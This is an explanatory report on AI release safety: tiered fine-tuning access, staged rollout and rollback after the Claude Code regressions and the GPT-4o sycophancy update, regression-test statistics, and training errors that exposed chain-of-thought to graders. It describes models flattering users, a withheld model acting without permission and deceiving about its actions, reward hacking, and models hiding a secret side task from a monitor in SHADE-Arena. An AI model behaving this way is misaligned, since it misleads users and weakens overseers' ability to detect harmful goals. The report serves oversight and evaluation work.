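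With tiered access, a provider can require less of most customers. Anyone might tune a weaker model with fixed settings and a limit on training time. Customers who want a stronger model or control over settings would have to prove who they are and accept closer monitoring. The provider can also reserve its most expensive checks, such as ten audits and a review, for the jobs that could do the most damage. The main difficulty is deciding which models are weak enough for the open tier, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original model refused to use.

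Whatever the tier, the provider can test a tuned model before the customer gets access. Simply sending the model harmful requests is a poor way to find codes and triggers, but it would easily reveal the damage done by the ten harmless examples, which a data filter would miss. The provider could also use the results to warn honest customers whose training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, and offer to repeat the job with some safety examples added, without accusing anyone.

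Closing the service would stop this kind of misuse completely, but OpenAI's customers have described what they lose when that happens. One wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on the company's forum, that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to give a character a consistent personality. Another asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted. People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, and others may manage well with a newer model and a good prompt. But a wrongly rejected customer also loses the ability to tune a model, often without knowing why. She needs a way to appeal to a person, who has to explain the rejection without telling attackers which examples exposed them.

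## Testing, staged release and rollback of approved changes

A provider's own change could harm customers even if every required person had approved it and the provider had screened its customers perfectly. To catch such a change, staff have to observe its effects, first in tests and then on a small number of users. They also need a way to withdraw it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026 many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

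On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the tool seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

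On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a session after a break faster and cheaper. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made each edit. The new code should have deleted older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted all but the latest block at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude lost the record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also interfered with the cache that lowers the cost of repeated requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. This case falls between an accident and an approved harmful change, because the reviewers had approved the code but not what it did.

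On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added the previously mentioned instruction to shorten answers to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. It had passed weeks of testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

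### Why the decline looked like random variation

Each change affected different sessions at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in force | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and the deletion bug | The same users, and anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 7–9 April | The deletion bug | Users who resumed an idle session |
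| 10–15 April | None of the three | Nobody |
| 16–19 April | The length limit | Users in general |

Two programmers comparing notes on 8 April could have disagreed completely because one finished her work in a single sitting and the other returned to his after lunch. Complaints are also a poor signal by themselves, because a company that gets them all the time can't easily tell when they are justified. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, while OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly.

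Averages can also hide this kind of fault. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and cuts their success rate from 60% to 40%. The affected users lose a third of their successes, but the average over all sessions falls by only one percentage point. To see the problem, someone would have to compare resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones, and they would need a reason to think of doing so.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff used internal versions of the tool, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and could see the related code, but not when it ran on Opus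 4.6. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug is not enough to show how often the reviewer would find new ones.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing first. This kind of analysis may reveal changes in behaviour that a pass rate misses, but comparing earlier and later sessions can't rule out that the tasks also changed.

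Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line. More of its staff will use the exact public version. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model, and any change that might make the tool less capable will go out gradually.

The new prompt tests would probably have caught the length limit, because a broader set of evaluations did catch it later. Using the public version might not have exposed the deletion bug, which was mostly hidden there too. No additional test would have settled which default reasoning effort to choose, but a gradual release could have shown Anthropic that users disliked the new default before everyone had it.

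### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o changed the weights themselves. The model ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

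One of the improvements added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the individual changes.

A small sum with invented scores shows how this could happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and feedback has a weight of w, the totals are

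candid: 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9w

They are equal when 0.3 = 0.5w, or w = 0.6. Above that weight, training favours the flattering answer. Two changes that are harmless separately can also cross the threshold together:

| Weight of main reward | Weight of feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
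| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Adding feedback at a weight of 0.5 leaves the candid answer ahead of the flattering one, and so does reducing the main reward to 0.8. Making both changes puts the flattering answer ahead. A team that tested each change only against the old version would have approved both.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one. The group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the A/B test.

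That test was weaker evidence than it appeared because, like the new reward, it partly measured whether users liked an answer at the time. A model that had learned to win users' approval would therefore do well on it. Adding more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started rolling ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o.

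OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release, even if it couldn't measure them exactly. In September 2026 it withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without permission, and was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had done.

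A month earlier, OpenAI had been less cautious. It released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol that did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Those conversations were deliberately difficult. An experiment with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring. Unlike the A/B test of 2025, this experiment measured the harm itself. But conversations about self-harm are probably a small share of the total, so finding no increase is weak evidence unless the experiment was very large.

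### Regression suites and prompt lines

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that a company runs on the old and new versions of a system to find anything that got worse. For the shop assistant from earlier examples, the suite might contain questions about refunds, attempts to get a forbidden discount, and ordinary conversations that staff have marked as good or bad. After each incident, the shop should add tasks that would have exposed the fault.

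The test suite can only inform a release decision, because many changes improve one thing and worsen another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6 Luna that flatters less and answers more briefly. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI knew this and released it anyway. Whether that was right depends on how harmful flattery is compared with factual errors, which the suite cannot measure.

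To find out which part of a prompt causes a problem, engineers can remove one line at a time and rerun the suite, a method called ablation. A 40-line prompt requires 41 runs, one with the full prompt and one with each line removed. The results can mislead if lines interact. For example, if two lines each tell the model to be brief, removing only one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic wrote that its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes. Removing each pair of lines as well would take another 780 runs, so engineers usually have to guess which pairs matter.

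### How many tasks a test needs

A score depends partly on chance, because a different set of tasks would give a slightly different result even if nothing else had changed. Suppose the old version passes 60% of tasks and the new one 57%. This example assumes that Anthropic's 3% drop meant percentage points, which Anthropic didn't specify.

By convention, a test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where nothing has changed (5% significance) and detect a real fall in 80% of cases (80% power). If each version gets its own independently chosen tasks, the number needed per version is

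n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution correspond to the two conventions. The products in the second bracket measure how much each version's results vary from task to task. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall one third as large takes about nine times as many tasks.

With only 1,000 tasks per version, the test would detect the 3-point fall about 27% of the time, so a result of "no regressions" would be quite likely even if the change had done real damage.

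Running both versions on the same tasks considerably reduces the number of tasks needed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one version passes and the other fails. Suppose two versions get different results on 100 of 1,000 tasks, with the old version passing 65 of those and the new one 35. If the versions were equally good, the split would be like 100 tosses of a fair coin, and a result at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur about 0.2% of the time. Someone who compared the two totals as if they came from separate tasks would calculate about 9% and might dismiss the fall as chance.

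The saving depends on how often the versions disagree:

| Fall from 60% | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, versions disagree on 20% | Same tasks, versions disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,530 | 620 | 310 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 1 point | 37,800 | 15,700 | 7,800 |

Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as a typical disagreement rate when the new version is a compressed copy of the old model. Different models disagree more often, and the rate for an edited prompt could fall anywhere in this range. Random word choices cause some disagreement even between two runs of the same version. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that testing both models on the same tasks reduced the number of tasks required by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard.

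Companies can also drop tasks that both versions almost always pass or almost always fail, since running them costs money without revealing a difference. Kübler and colleagues cut one large benchmark nearly in half this way and kept most of the informative tasks. However, a suite made up only of informative tasks no longer measures how well the system does in general.

Related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks, because ten tasks about the same piece of software may all fail for one reason. Kotawala allowed for this in a benchmark of 12,032 questions by grouping them by subject, which raised the number of adjacent rankings that the benchmark was too small to support from four out of nine to six.

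Many companies have far smaller test suites. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Even though its best five systems disagree on only 3.6% of the items, the benchmark can reliably separate them only if their scores differ by 3.6 points, at a stricter significance level of 1%. For one language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to differ by about 34 points. A company that tests its Spanish prompt on 26 questions will therefore detect only very large failures, such as the assistant no longer answering in Spanish.

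Running many evaluations creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a company runs 20 unrelated evaluations at the 5% significance level on a change that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one raises an alarm. Anthropic's 3% drop could be due to chance, since it appeared on only one evaluation in a broad set and the company hasn't published the number of tasks, but its appearance in two different models makes that less likely. Given the uncertainty, removing the line was sensible because the company lost little by doing so.

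### Release to a small share of users

After the tests, the company can give the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare them with everyone else over the same days. Comparing them with the previous week's users instead would mix the effect of the change with the effects of any holiday or news event. Each user should stay in the same group, because someone who switches between versions from one message to the next can't judge either.

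A small share protects users but makes the test slower. Suppose that the shop's assistant has 2,000 independent conversations a day and that staff can tell which ones succeeded. The same 3-point fall would take this long to detect:

| Share of users with the new version | Conversations needed on the new version | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,160 | 108 |
| 10% | 2,370 | 12 |
| 50% | 4,230 | 4 |

When the new version gets a smaller share, it needs fewer conversations because the comparison group is larger, but collecting them takes longer. The shop would probably choose 10% and accept that it will miss smaller falls. For ChatGPT in 2025, a 1% share would have meant about five million people a week, enough to detect a tiny difference. A company of that size has more trouble deciding what to measure than collecting enough data.

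A soak period is the minimum time a change must spend at one stage before it reaches more users, even if early results look good. It gives slow faults time to appear. A five-minute test session could not have triggered Claude Code's deletion bug, which needed an hour without activity. OpenAI's weekend of monitoring in April 2025 was a kind of soak period, but it came after the update had reached everyone.

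An automatic stop rule returns users to the old version as soon as a chosen measure passes a limit. The shop might set the limit at a complaint rate 2 percentage points above the comparison group's, after at least 500 conversations. Staff should write the rule before the release, when nobody is yet attached to the new version.

Checking results repeatedly increases the number of false alarms. If a program applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points during a release, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Some statistical methods remain valid however often results are checked, but Kotawala found that they roughly double the threshold a difference has to pass. A company can reasonably accept more false alarms when deciding whether to stop a release, because an unnecessary stop only delays it. It should require stronger evidence before giving the change to more people.

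Stop rules work best for obvious failures, such as error messages or empty answers. A rule based on thumbs-up ratings would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since users were rating it well.

### Rolling back a prompt, an adapter or a model

| What the company restores | What it needs | How long it takes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The old text | Often minutes, but longer if the prompt is part of an app that users have to update | Useful edits made since |
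| Adapter | The old file and the exact base model it fits | Probably minutes to hours | Whatever the newer adapter had learned |
| Fully trained model | The old checkpoint, its matching prompt and settings, and enough machines | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Every improvement in the same update |
| Model with no good checkpoint left | Corrected data or rewards and a new training run | Possibly weeks or longer | The use of the model in the meantime |

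OpenAI could change GPT-4o's prompt in one night, but it restored the earlier model gradually to keep the service stable. The rollback also removed the update's fresher data and other improvements. If OpenAI had released the changes separately, it might have been able to keep the good ones, but it would have needed more training runs and tests.

A company usually has to roll back a model and its prompt together. Anthropic wrote the length limit for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and made them worse. A company that restores an old model but keeps the new prompt may run a combination that nobody has tested. The signed manifest described earlier prevents this if it lists the model, prompt and settings for each release.

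Someone also needs to confirm that the rollback worked. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic announced the removal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", whereas Anthropic had withdrawn numerical limits, so both accounts may be true.

Rolling back a faulty version does not undo what people did with its answers. During the GPT-4o episode, according to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. InfoQ quotes a comment on Claude Code pointing out that in automated work a drop in quality can go unnoticed for several tasks. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which compensated them for lost usage but not for lost work. After a rollback, the company also has to keep the faulty version's answers and ratings out of later training data.

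A rollback also restores the old version's faults. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The lawsuits don't prove that the model caused the harm, and they aren't specifically about the April update. But GPT-4o stayed in use after the rollback, so the restored version may have had a milder form of the same problem.

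### Urgent safety fixes

The main objection to slow release is that it also delays repairs. If users have found a way to get dangerous instructions from a model, limiting a fix to 1% of the service for a week leaves the other 99% open to abuse. OpenAI's prompt edit of April 2025 supports the objection, because it reduced much of the flattery immediately, while the more careful model rollback took another day.

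The strength of the objection depends on the size of the two risks. Suppose that staging delays a fix by 24 hours for nearly everyone, and that the fix has a 2% chance of being faulty. A faulty fix would harm a million users before being withdrawn if the company released it to everyone at once, but only 10,000 if it went to 1% first. Staging therefore spares 0.02 × 990,000 = 19,800 users on average. If the original fault harms more than 825 people an hour, the 24-hour delay harms more people than staging spares, and the company should release the fix to everyone immediately. If the fault harms 100 an hour, staging is better. These figures are invented, and all harms are assumed to be equally serious, but a company can make its own rough estimate.

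Operators can also usually choose a stage shorter than a day. With a one-hour stage, the break-even point in this example rises to 19,800 people harmed per hour. An hour is too short to reveal a slight decline, but the operators of a large service would discover within minutes that a new filter was blocking every request.

Skipping even a short stage of a release can cause an outage, as it did at the internet company Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it was gradually releasing a protection for its customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used web framework, when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They switched the tool off through a different system, which sent the setting to every server within seconds. The setting triggered an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic started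 returning errors. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes, but restoring service took 25 minutes in total.

Cloudflare's engineers used the fast system for a minor change that seemed to carry no risk to customers, not for the urgent fix, which didn't need it. A similar outage had occurred less than three weeks earlier, and Cloudflare was still working on staged release and quick rollback for its settings. AI companies face the same temptation to use a fast system for seemingly minor changes to prompts and filters.

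A company therefore needs a fast route for emergencies, but it should limit the route to changes whose delay would do serious harm. If restoring an approved version or switching off the affected feature doesn't solve the problem, the company has to write a new fix, shorten its staged release and run the full tests afterwards. Staff also have to practise using the emergency tools on the systems those tools are meant to control. Cloudflare's engineers had used their emergency switch many times and followed the written procedure, but they had never used the switch on that type of rule.

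## Keeping a training run to its specification

Tests and staged releases reveal a bad change through its effect on a model's answers, but some faults in a training run have no effect that users or testers would notice. Code can break a developer's rule about how the run should work while the model still learns its tasks. Replaying the run would only repeat the fault, so someone has to compare the code with the rule to find it.

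Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to hide their models' chains of thought from whatever sets the rewards, but both failed to do so in several models and took a long time to notice.

### Why the reward shouldn't depend on the reasoning

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows that it is about to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of the company's most advanced model at the time as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It did much better than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

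Rewarding a model for its reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of cheating. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task twice by writing the expected test results straight into the program, but its reasoning describes the trick in only one attempt. A grader that reads the reasoning may give that attempt 2 points out of 10 and the other 9, so training makes silent cheating more likely. A grader that sees only the program gives both attempts the same score, so the model gains nothing by hiding its plan.

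The chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning even without training pressure on it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview needs to write out long, complicated reasoning, so the model probably didn't do much of that reasoning about a topic missing from the text. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, expects training on the reasoning mainly to change what a model mentions, rather than to teach it to think without writing. The model might then stop making passing remarks about its intentions, and those remarks could be what a monitor needs.

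### Two errors at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a practice task). The affected episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

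On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed the larger error mentioned earlier, which exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. It was confined to tasks involving graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research has since applied it to all three models. Anthropic's February account of Opus 4.6 was incomplete because it covered a tiny fault but not a second, probably much larger one.

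Anthropic doesn't know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model is instructed to carry out a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 26%. In February, the company suggested that Opus 4.6 might have learned to leave the task out of its reasoning from training on earlier models' reasoning or on answers that contained reasoning-like text. The error disclosed in April is another possible cause. Separating the three would require retraining the model without the error.

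According to a reader's comment under Redwood Research's post, the affected share in later models was 7.8% for Opus 4.7 and much lower for Opus 4.8, but the reduction made no significant difference to how often the model escaped the monitor in SHADE-Arena. This is some evidence against a large effect. However, the two models differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have inherited earlier models' habits if it also learned from their reasoning.

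### Was the process inadequate?

Redwood Research argues that the incidents show Anthropic's processes were inadequate. It says the company should have reworked its development process after the small error so that reasoning couldn't reach the reward again. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable way to catch faulty tasks before training. It also points to Opus 4, whose reasoning had been exposed earlier, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

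Its main concern is future models. Developers will rely on safety tests to decide whether more capable models are safe to use, and an unnoticed training error can make those tests misleading. Redwood Research expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more of the work to AI.

The charge has weaknesses. The time estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood Research says it is speculating that the cause was many groups building practice tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. Both technical errors also affected Opus 4.6, so Anthropic may not have had a chance to learn from one before making the other. But if Anthropic knew about the smaller error while Mythos Preview was training, its failure to protect that model is harder to excuse, because a broad search for similar faults would probably have found the larger one.

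Redwood Research also concedes that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend much on readable reasoning, and it doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. These points make the errors less serious for these models, but they don't explain why Anthropic had no reliable way to check that it was following a rule it had stated publicly.

One reader replied to Redwood Research that the error was sloppy but harmless, because a program can verify the results of the affected tasks, so the model's reasoning should not have affected its reward. Someone answered in the same discussion that a grader model might also have judged these tasks. The grader's instructions could easily include the developer's general rules of conduct, and it would then mark down reasoning that stated an intention to misbehave. Even a grader asked only whether the task was complete might penalise a stated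 plan to cheat.

Anthropic's own account supports part of that answer. Anthropic says that the code receiving the reasoning in some cases included preference models, which predict which answers people would prefer. Nothing guarantees that a preference model will ignore reasoning in its input. For the remaining episodes, the reader may be right. A program that only checks the total in a spreadsheet gives the same score whatever the model's reasoning was. The 8% is the share of episodes in which the reasoning was exposed, and the share in which it changed a reward could be much smaller.

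### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. It found that some graders, language models that read the record of an attempt and score it, had been able to see the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

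Shortly before this, while criticizing Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and had noted how willingly those models described their intention to misbehave. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a model's frank reasoning that a company has followed its rule against training on that reasoning, and OpenAI itself had to search its records to find out.

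OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had done any damage:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score, a measure of how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
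- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately graded reasoning in separate experiments, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

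### What those tests could miss

The remaining concern is about rare remarks. In Redwood Research's example, a model mentions a hidden goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip.) A general comparison of graders would hardly register so few cases. The monitorability score could also stay the same, because the rest of the reasoning wouldn't change. But reinforcement learning now involves so much text that even this small share might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. If the run produced ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, the 15 in a million would amount to 150 million tokens.

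The comparison of graders was also not very precise. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases only because their instructions differ, and that variation could hide an effect of 1%. Redwood Research suggests averaging the scores from each kind of grader over several sets of instructions, then dividing the difference between the two averages by the normal spread of rewards. This would show directly how much of the reward came from the reasoning.

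Redwood Research estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed remarks about power-seeking or similar matters. OpenAI's staff told it that this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. If it had happened, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but the developer would have lost earlier evidence that the model had a harmful goal.

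The tests are more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. The company showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but kept the amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Redwood's review is a useful outside check on the reasoning, but Redwood could not independently check the data.

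### Rules that a program can check

A statement in a system card that the company doesn't train on reasoning has no effect on the training code. Engineers need a written list of conditions that must hold throughout the run, often called invariants, and a program that checks each one. Such a list might include the following:

| Condition | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| The reward does not depend on the chain of thought | Change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and score it again |
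| Better answers get higher rewards | Score pairs of answers that staff have already ranked |
| Safety tests stay out of the training data | Search the data for marker text that the tests contain |
| Monitors that will assess the finished model don't set its rewards | Compare the models that the reward code calls with an approved list |
| Hyperparameters have their approved values | Compare them at the start and after every restart |

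The check on ranked answers would have exposed the 2019 error that reversed the sign of the reward before training started. Anthropic already uses marker text to exclude public test sets from training, and it keeps the results of its monitors and audits out of the reward. Before training, it also checks practice tasks for ways to cheat and for instructions that don't match the reward. These checks found many problems but missed some, and Anthropic hasn't measured how effective they are. An inspector looking for ways to cheat may easily overlook an extra field in the reward code's input.

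The wording of each condition determines what it allows. Besides the error, Anthropic reports a second exception to its rule for Mythos Preview. Filters with access to the reasoning had selected some of the examples that the model learned to imitate. These filters never gave the model a reward, but they influenced which kinds of reasoning it copied. A condition that mentions only rewards allows this, so ruling it out requires a condition that forbids any selection by reasoning. The developer has to decide which it wants, name someone responsible for the condition, and record any exceptions. A program could not have checked a rule for Opus 4 while Anthropic was still unclear about what it wanted.

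### Withholding the reasoning

The simplest protection is to give the reward code only the data it is allowed to use. Reinforcement learning software might store each attempt as a record with fields for the task, the reasoning, the actions and the final answer. If every team's reward code receives the whole record, every team has to remember to ignore the reasoning. A typed interface avoids this by declaring which fields the reward code accepts, such as the task, actions and answer. One shared program then copies only those fields into a new record for the reward code. Before the run, an automatic check rejects any reward code that tries to read the reasoning.

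Types don't help if the software joins the whole attempt into one text before passing it to the grader. The interface then specifies only that the grader receives text, and the reasoning can be anywhere in it. The shared program therefore has to remove the reasoning before joining the rest. The reward code should also run separately from the stored attempts, or it could read the full record from a log or file.

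Some reward rules legitimately need information about the reasoning. A team that wants shorter reasoning might need its length, which the interface can supply without the text, as an approved exception. Withholding reasoning is harder when the model writes it in its answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally produces reasoning-like text in its answers to users. The interface can't withhold this text without also withholding part of the answer that the grader has to judge.

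### Changing only the reasoning

A typed interface can contain mistakes too, so engineers need to test the complete system. Redwood Research proposes taking random attempts, changing the chain of thought while leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the reward changes. If x is the task, z the reasoning and y everything else the model did, the condition is

R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)

for any replacement reasoning z′. The replacements should include text that a grader would be likely to notice, such as an open plan to cheat or a confident claim that the answer is correct. Replacing one sensible explanation with another might leave the score unchanged even if the grader had read both.

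With ordinary reward code, the two scores should be identical. A language model used as a grader may give different scores to the same text, so the engineers first have to measure this variation by scoring unchanged attempts repeatedly. Detecting a small effect then takes many scores, about 1,570 for each version if the standard deviation is 1 point and the average shift is 0.1 points, at 5% significance and 80% power.

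Comparing the grader's inputs takes less work than comparing its scores and is a stricter test. The test program saves the exact text that reaches the grader, changes the model's reasoning, and saves the text again. If the two texts and everything else the grader can access are identical, the reward cannot depend on the reasoning, even if the scores vary. The test would also flag a spreadsheet checker that receives the reasoning but ignores it, which is useful because a later edit could replace the checker with a language model that reads the reasoning.

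Software companies routinely run integration tests, which check that separate parts work together, before they release code. Another commenter under Redwood Research's post therefore called this kind of error a solved problem, but the tests have to cover every training environment (a practice task with its scoring code), including late additions. Anthropic added several environments for Mythos Preview after problems appeared in early internal use. Tests run only at the start would have missed any fault in them. The training system should block any new or edited environment until it passes the tests.

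### How many episodes to inspect

People can also look for exposed reasoning by reading a random sample of what the reward code received. As with the earlier spot checks, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the share of affected episodes and k is the number of episodes sampled.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
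|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Anthropic error, Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI error, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Smaller Anthropic error, Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The last row uses the upper limit that Anthropic gave, so the true number of samples would be higher. At one minute each, 30,000 samples would take a person 500 hours.

These results support Redwood Research's claim that reading 100 samples would probably have exposed the 8% error. The reader would have had to know that the reward code's input should not include reasoning, and would have needed to see that exact input, because an ordinary transcript normally includes the reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that the smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, and that there may be no representative sample to read before the first full training run.

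Sampling by environment works much better for rare faults. If one of a run's 2,000 environments always exposes the reasoning but supplies only 0.01% of the episodes, checking one episode from each environment will reveal the fault in 2,000 checks. A fault that appears only under certain conditions may need more episodes per environment. It is worth taking extra samples late in training, because Redwood Research considers that stage particularly influential and the smaller error was concentrated there. A program that compares fields can also check every episode as it happens, leaving people free to look for faults that nobody has written a test for.

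When a check fails during training, the system should pause the affected environment and keep its records. The developer can then continue with the other tasks while deciding whether to return to a checkpoint from before the fault. A developer that finds the fault only after release, as both companies did, must either retrain the finished model or try to show that the effect was small.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even when it is kept out of the reward. Redwood Research notes that rewarding good-looking answers can also change the reasoning, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its habits. It thinks either could matter more than the small share of episodes in which OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning. The developer therefore also has to measure how much the reasoning reveals at several points in training, even when every automatic check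 has passed.
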